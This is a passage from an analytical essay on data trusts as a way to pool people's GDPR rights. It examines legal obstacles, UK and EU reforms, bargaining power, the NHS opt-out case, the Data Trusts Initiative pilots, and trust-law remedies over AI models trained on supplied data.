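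The later view is more convincing. Article 80 mainly concerns complaints and court cases, which often have special rules about who may represent someone else. Permission to represent people there does not imply a ban on requesting data from a supermarket for them. Lawyers already request data for their clients, and Worker Info Exchange, a British organisation, has made thousands of access requests for gig-economy workers, according to the UK government's *Data intermediaries* (2025), its response to a call for evidence.

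Controllers still use the wording of the law as a reason to turn intermediaries away, and a trustee has little leverage if controllers feel free to ignore its mandate. The UK government's consultation paper *Empowering people through data intermediaries* (2026) reports that people often read the right to portability in particular as one that only the data subject can exercise.

Even an effective mandate does not create a trust. On McFarlane's account, a trustee must hold a specific right, and someone with a mandate holds none of the member's data rights. In law, that person is the member's agent. An agent can still owe the member fiduciary duties, including loyalty. The member could also normally cancel the mandate at any time, which fits Delacroix and Lawrence's wish for people to be able to switch trusts.

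A trust could still exist alongside the mandates. Once a trustee had used the mandates to obtain data or negotiate a contract with a research group, it could hold the resulting contractual rights, and any money it received, on trust for the members. This would be a true trust, and a court could supervise how the trustee ran it. But the trust property would include only what the trustee had obtained by using the data rights, which would themselves stay with the members.

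A mandate may be good enough for most purposes. Its main drawback is that it gives the trustee less control. A member can still deal with the supermarket herself, so a company in a dispute with the trustee could offer members a discount to accept its terms directly. Assigning the right to the trustee might prevent this, but members would lose a right that exists to protect them. Delacroix and Lawrence wanted a trust to have bargaining power and also be easy to leave, and those aims conflict here.

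### Changes in the law since 2019

The EU regulated data intermediaries in the Data Governance Act of 2022. According to the UK government, an organisation must notify a regulator before offering intermediary services, and can ask the regulator for confirmation that it follows the rules, which entitles it to display a common logo. The scheme assumes that third parties can exercise people's data rights, which supports the 2022 article. The Act gives less support to assignment, because its preamble describes data rights as personal rights that people cannot waive.

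In November 2025 the European Commission proposed, as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus, to move these rules into the Data Act and make registration voluntary. The proposal would also remove the requirement for a business to provide intermediary services through a separate legal entity. That would make it cheaper to start an intermediary and easier for a company with other interests in data to run one. Delacroix and Lawrence would welcome the first effect but not the second.

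Britain's Property (Digital Assets etc) Act 2025 makes little difference to whether data rights can be held in trust. Personal property in English law traditionally consisted of things people can physically possess and rights they can enforce in court. Under the Act, a digital thing can be property even if it fits neither category. This mainly benefits owners of assets such as cryptocurrency tokens, which only one person can control at a time. But many organisations can hold the same personal data at once, and the Act does not declare such data to be property. A trust of rights does not need data to be property anyway, and the Act does not make rights under the GDPR assignable.

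The UK government ran a call for evidence on data intermediaries from March to May 2025 and received 59 responses from intermediaries, businesses, law firms, academics and others. Most respondents thought the law was unclear, particularly on whether people can delegate data rights such as access and portability. Some wanted the government to impose a fiduciary duty on intermediaries.

Respondents also described commercial barriers that a clearer law would not remove. According to the UK government's summary, controllers have little reason to release data that may help a competitor. Many offer a slow download in a non-standard format instead of sending the data directly to another service. This puts users off, and controllers then see little demand for anything better. Some respondents believed that controllers deliberately made the process difficult by asking for excessive information or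 writing restrictive terms of service. Controllers replied that they need to check who is asking and whether the person really agreed. This is a fair point, because fraudsters could pose as intermediaries.

The UK government's consultation, opened on 8 June 2026, sets out several options. The most direct is to amend the UK GDPR to state that people can delegate their data rights and that third parties can exercise them. This is essentially the legislation that Delacroix and Lawrence asked for in 2019. It would settle the argument about mandates, but it would not make data rights assignable, so the rights would remain outside the trust. The government also doubts that the change alone would do much to make people trust intermediaries.

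Another option is to authorise intermediaries, through anything from a simple notification to a full licence, and perhaps to require controllers to accept requests from authorised ones. This duty could help trustees more than a clearer right to delegate, because it deals with the refusals and delays that intermediaries complain about. But a full licence would be expensive, and Delacroix and Lawrence's first condition was that people should be able to set up new trusts fairly easily.

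A third option would make the largest digital companies provide direct connections for transferring data. Some already offer these in Britain because EU law requires them in Europe, but could withdraw them at any time. The remaining options are voluntary certification, codes of practice and new guidance from the data protection regulator. The government admits that the regulator's earlier guidance did not have the desired effect on controllers.

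Not everyone agrees that legislation is necessary. medConfidential's *DSIT data intermediaries* (2026), a response from a group that campaigns for medical privacy, notes that the NHS has dealt with information intermediaries for more than thirty years. The group's main worry is that intermediaries have to make a profit, so they compete to allow uses of data that others refuse, in a "race to the bottom". The NHS example shows that intermediaries can operate under existing law in one sector, but not whether a supermarket must answer a portability request from a trustee.

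The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), which ran the consultation, extended it on 27 August 2026. *Read outs from data consultation events*, by Tait (2026) for the campaign group Open Data Manchester, reported that it had closed by 7 September. The government has said it will consider the responses before finalising its proposals.

The consultation paper also suggests how little money may be at stake for each person. It cites an estimate by Britain's competition regulator that if Google had to provide a direct connection for search data, and 50,000 to 100,000 more people used it, they would gain around £1 million a year in total, or roughly £10 to £20 each. A trustee who took a share of that to cover costs would need a great many members.

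## Whether competing trusts would give people bargaining power

Even if trustees can lawfully exercise their members' data rights, a controller has little reason to negotiate unless it stands to lose something. Delacroix and Lawrence expect bargaining power to arise in roughly four steps:

1. People join a trust.
2. The trust pools their data rights.
3. The trustees can credibly threaten to withdraw members' data from a controller, or to take it to another one.
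4. The controller offers better terms to keep the data.

Delacroix and Lawrence play down bargaining power in one passage as a "side effect" of pooling. But their conclusion treats a successful trust's influence over data controllers as key to correcting the imbalance of power, so much of their case depends on whether the steps in their argument for bargaining power follow from one another.

### From joining to withdrawing

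Delacroix and Lawrence worry that only well-informed people would join a trust. A trust's bargaining power also depends on how many of a particular data controller's users belong to it. A trust with 100,000 members may include only a few hundred customers of any one insurer.

People also need a reason to join when they could let others do the bargaining. Delacroix and Lawrence's proposal partly provides one, because a platform would handle each user's data on the terms agreed with that user's trust, which non-members would not get. But if the trustees persuaded a platform to change how it ranks posts for everyone, non-members would benefit without paying fees.

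Pooling rights has some value even without a threat to withdraw data. The study of access requests that Delacroix and Lawrence cite argues that people can shift power towards citizens by using the right of access collectively. Trustees who compared thousands of replies could spot practices that no single reply would reveal, but they would still need a way to make the controller change them. They could not safely use the requests just to run up the controller's costs, because the GDPR lets controllers refuse manifestly excessive requests.

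Withdrawal is the hardest step. Delacroix and Lawrence say that a trust must be able to withdraw data to have any power, but the GDPR's right to erasure has large gaps. Even a complete right would be hard to use. A social media site can't show someone's posts to their friends without processing the posts, so withdrawing all of a member's data means closing the account. A trust's threat to do this would be like a union's threat to strike. It would be only as strong as the members' willingness to go without the service, and people who joined a trust to avoid thinking about their data may not be very willing.

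Partial withdrawal would hurt members less than closing their accounts. Under the GDPR, people can object to the use of their data for direct marketing, and the controller cannot override them. Trustees could use this right to reduce a company's advertising income while members kept their accounts. Delacroix and Lawrence concentrate on access, portability and erasure, but the right to object to marketing may give trustees a more credible threat than any of these.

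Being able to move members' data gives a trust bargaining power only if there is another suitable company to move it to. Supermarkets compete for the same shoppers, so trustees could offer members' purchase records to whichever chain accepted their terms. A member of a social network gains much less from moving her data, because her friends stay behind.

A controller also keeps what it has already learned. Delacroix and Lawrence describe how platforms test adverts and news items on large numbers of users to see what holds the attention of people with particular profiles. If a member's data is later erased, the platform can still apply the results of those tests to everyone else.

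### What a million opt-outs achieved

The best evidence that data controllers give way when people withhold data comes from a case in the English health service that involved no data trust. In May 2021 NHS Digital, which then managed national health data for England, announced a new system for collecting patients' records from general practitioners (GPs) for research and planning. It would treat patients as having consented unless they opted out. More than a million people opted out within a month, according to *Unlocking the promise of UK health data* (Redhead, Bowden and colleagues, 2025). NHS Digital postponed the programme and promised to redesign it "from the ground up".

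The programme would have covered the records of 55 million people, according to the Global Partnership on AI survey. So fewer than 2% of them stopped it, which suggests that trustees might not need to represent most of a controller's users to have bargaining power. One reason is that some groups opt out more than others, so the remaining records underrepresent them and can mislead researchers. Devaney (2023), the healthcare lawyer who led a later study of the opt-outs, reports that rates ranged from 4% in the North East and Yorkshire to 7% in London, and that people in their thirties were the most likely to opt out.

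However, NHS Digital was a public body under heavy criticism, and patients could refuse before it had collected anything under the new system. A commercial platform usually has the data already and has less to fear from political embarrassment. Redhead and colleagues attribute the patients' success to the collective value of their data, but it is hard to separate the effect of that value from the effect of political pressure.

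The patients could only agree or refuse to share their records. They stopped the programme, but nobody could negotiate on their behalf for a version they would accept, and Redhead and colleagues found little sign of progress on the redesign. Yet their interviewees were generally willing to share records for research that helped the NHS, and objected mainly to secrecy and to private companies making a profit. A trustee could have offered NHS Digital the records on condition that the programme was run openly and no private company profited from it. This is a good argument for having trustees even where people can already withhold their data.

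### People outside the trust

A trust could win excellent terms and still fail to protect its members from what others do with data. Porcaro (2021), in *In trust, data*, imagines patients with the same chronic illness who contribute their records to a shared registry and decide together how to use them. Researchers use the records to build a model that makes predictions about patients. Hospitals may use it to decide whom to treat first, and other organisations may use it to discriminate against people they expect to become ill. The model can be applied to anyone with the condition, including people who chose a more cautious registry, refused to join one or never knew any existed.

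Porcaro gives the example of a model that predicts Alzheimer's disease from a person's writing. Doctors could use it for preventive care, but an employer could build it into software that screens job applicants. An applicant who had never shared a medical record would be just as exposed as the people whose data trained the model.

Data is valuable largely because a sample reveals things about a whole population, as Porcaro notes, citing the legal scholar Salomé Viljoen. Her relational theory of data governance covers both how data connects people who resemble each other and how each person relates to the company collecting the data. A trust deals mainly with the relationship between the person and the company.

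This also weakens the trustees' threat to withdraw their members' data. If a cautious trust refuses to supply data to a controller, the controller can train its model on data from a permissive trust's members and use the model on everyone, including the cautious trust's members.

Trustees' undivided loyalty to their members can leave outsiders worse off. Trustees who sell access to their members' writing at a good price may have fully met their duty, even if other people lose their jobs because of the resulting model. Unless the trust's terms allow it, trustees may not sacrifice their members' interests to protect those people.

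Delacroix and Lawrence could reply that individual consent has the same flaw. Someone who clicks "accept" also helps to train models that affect strangers, and probably never thinks about them. Trustees can at least ask what a model is for before they release the data. The model will harm some of the trust's own members too, and the larger the share of the affected people a trust represents, the more of the harm its trustees must consider. Founders could also name outsiders as beneficiaries, as in the family trust for genetic data, or create a trust whose purpose is to help everyone with a certain disease.

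Delacroix and Lawrence also want legislation to limit the choices that every trust can make. Their example is a duty to share some health data, but a law could also forbid trusts to supply data for screening job applicants. That would stop a permissive trust from undermining a cautious one, but an employer could still buy a screening model from a company that had collected its data without dealing with any trust.

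Only a rule against using such models in hiring would close that gap, and it would protect people whether or not trusts existed. The best reply to Porcaro is therefore that regulation should deal with most of the harm from inferences. Delacroix and Lawrence always meant trusts to complement regulation, and trusts could still bargain over members' own records, including who sees them and how long a company keeps them.

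### Twenty trusts or three

Competition divides people among smaller trusts, which can reduce their bargaining power. Suppose a platform has 12 million users, all in trusts of equal size. The platform earns £10 a year from each person's data and loses that income if their trust withdraws. The trustees want stricter privacy terms, which would cost the platform £2 a year for each user who gets them.

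| | Twenty trusts | Three trusts |
|---|---|---|
| Members in each trust | 600,000 | 4 million |
| Share of the platform's users | 5% | 33% |
| Platform's yearly loss if one trust withdraws | £6 million | £40 million |
| Yearly cost of better terms for that trust's members | £1.2 million | £8 million |
| Yearly cost of better terms for all users | £24 million | £24 million |

If the platform can give better terms to one trust's members alone, it should agree whether the trust is one of three or one of twenty, because the smaller trust threatens a smaller loss but also asks for a cheaper concession. Size matters when the platform would have to extend the terms to everyone, perhaps because the change affects the whole service or because the other trusts would demand the same terms. One of twenty trusts would then fail, because the platform would rather lose £6 million than spend £24 million,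 but one of three would succeed.

The example assumes that each person's data is worth the same, which is often untrue. If a company uses data to estimate an average, losing a random 5% of its sample increases the margin of error by less than 3%, while losing a third increases it by about 22%. A small general trust would therefore have little influence over such a company, but a small trust for people with a rare disease might have a lot over researchers who could not find other patients.

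Easy switching also makes it harder for small trusts to bargain. If one of twenty trusts withdrew from the platform, members who missed the service could move to a more permissive trust, and the platform could encourage them by offering that trust's members extra features. With only three trusts, members would have fewer alternatives, but someone who wanted to share data with hospitals and not with drug companies might find no trust that suited them.

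Delacroix and Lawrence seem to expect some concentration, since they think trusts with popular terms will gain influence. People with less common views could still choose a smaller trust, but it might have to accept whatever terms the largest trusts negotiated.

Trusts could also form coalitions that agree on a few minimum terms and threaten to withdraw together, while each trust keeps its own policies on everything else. This is probably the most promising way to combine choice with bargaining power. Trusts would agree most easily on matters such as security, which nearly all members want. A trust seeking the highest financial return and one seeking the lowest risk would agree on much less. Competition law might also prevent rival trusts from jointly fixing a price for data.

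### The Data Trusts Initiative and its pilots

The University of Cambridge launched the Data Trusts Initiative in October 2020 to put the idea into practice. Lawrence and Delacroix co-chaired it, with support from the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation. The initiative funded research projects and three pilots.

Gardner (2022) announced the first two pilots in March 2022. One was in Brixham, a fishing town in Devon, where the architects Natasha Nicholson and Pamela Charlick wanted residents to decide together how to use local data. They hoped this would help with planning, health and the environment. Prospect Brixham's *Our Data Our Place* (2022) describes a year-long project "to establish a community data trust", with workshops and a data competition.

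Neither Gardner's announcement nor the front page of the Brixham website gives a number of participants or reports that the trust was set up. Prospect Brixham, the organisation behind the project, is still active. It is listed as a partner in *Stories of Us*, a 2026 University of Plymouth project on how communities can use data and storytelling to influence local decisions. The description of *Stories of Us* identifies it as a community interest company, a company that exists to benefit a community, and does not mention a data trust.

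The second pilot concerned Born in Scotland, a study intended to follow many pregnancies and the children born from them during the 2020s. Participants in such studies usually give broad consent at the start and can withdraw later. Jessica Bell of the University of Warwick led the pilot, which explored whether a trust could give participants, and eventually the children, a continuing say in how their data is used. University of Warwick's *Born in Scotland Data Trust* names the team and its partners but doesn't report the number of participants, any results or the trust's final legal form. The study was a partner in the pilot, so even a working trust would have tested cooperation with a willing data controller more than bargaining power.

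The third pilot, the General Practice Data Trust, is the best documented. Devaney and her colleagues at the University of Manchester surveyed 184 patients and 86 GPs, interviewed 18 people and held two focus groups with 22 participants to find out why people had opted out of the NHS programme and whether a trust would change their minds. Participants generally liked the idea, and some wanted patients to make up most of the board. Others feared that the trust would become a "little silo" or have "a compliant board of trustees". The focus group members were not typical patients, since Redhead and colleagues recruited them through a patients' newsletter and at least ten had a professional or voluntary role in health or care.

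Redhead and colleagues propose that a GP data trust should be a charitable incorporated organisation, a form of charity that can make contracts in its own name. They reject an ordinary company because its directors owe their duties to the company itself. A charity must work exclusively for the public benefit, which suits patients who want to give something back to the NHS. Charitable status would suit only some of the trusts that Delacroix and Lawrence had in mind, because a charity's purpose could not be to earn its members the highest return.

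The Manchester team later built an online portal where people could set conditions on the use of their health data, and tested it in two focus groups. According to the University of Manchester's *General Practice Data Trust (GPDT) Projects*, participants broadly supported the idea, but the biggest challenge was that people would need to learn much more about health data before they could take control of it. This matters for the first step of the bargaining argument, because people who do not understand the choices will find it hard to pick a trust.

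Redhead and colleagues say that the GP study never aimed to establish a working trust. It pooled no data rights, negotiated with no large controller and faced no competitor. The accounts of the Brixham and Scottish pilots do not mention pooled rights, such negotiations or competitors either. Devaney's statement in January 2023 that the initiative had gone from theory to "real-world deployment" in three years was therefore somewhat overstated. The latest item on the University of Cambridge news page for the initiative is the announcement of March 2022.

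A 2021 survey by the Global Partnership on AI found that existing projects performed many of the functions of a data trust but struggled to provide all of them. One of its case studies is Driver's Seat, a driver-owned cooperative that analyses its members' data to help them work more effectively. Members can benefit from the analysis without any platform changing its terms, which may make such a cooperative easier to start than a trust that depends on bargaining.

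### Data for training AI models

Trustees may be too late if they withdraw data after a company has trained an AI model on it, because erasing the records does not remove what the model has learned. Porcaro suggests using trust law to deal with this. A developer who wanted a dataset would hold it as trustee, and the supplier would be both settlor and beneficiary. If the developer trained a model that the terms did not allow, the supplier could claim the model or make the developer retrain it without the data. The supplier would not have to prove harm. Under the same principle, courts already give the beneficiary the profit when a trustee buys land with $10,000 of trust money and sells it for $15,000.

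This makes the user of the data its trustee, which Delacroix and Lawrence rejected because of the conflict of interest. An organisation with good lawyers might be able to police a developer anyway, but thousands of individuals could not. The two ideas could work together if a bottom-up trust collected its members' data and its independent trustees supplied it to developers on Porcaro's terms.

Porcaro's closest working example is the Structural Genomics Consortium, a research organisation that supplied laboratory chemicals to scientists. The scientists agreed to act as trustees and not to seek intellectual property rights over uses of the chemicals. If a scientist broke the agreement, the consortium could claim those rights and open them to everyone. Porcaro gives no example of anyone recovering an AI model in this way. He also points out that a developer might obtain the same information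 from another source, in which case the original supplier would have no claim over the model.
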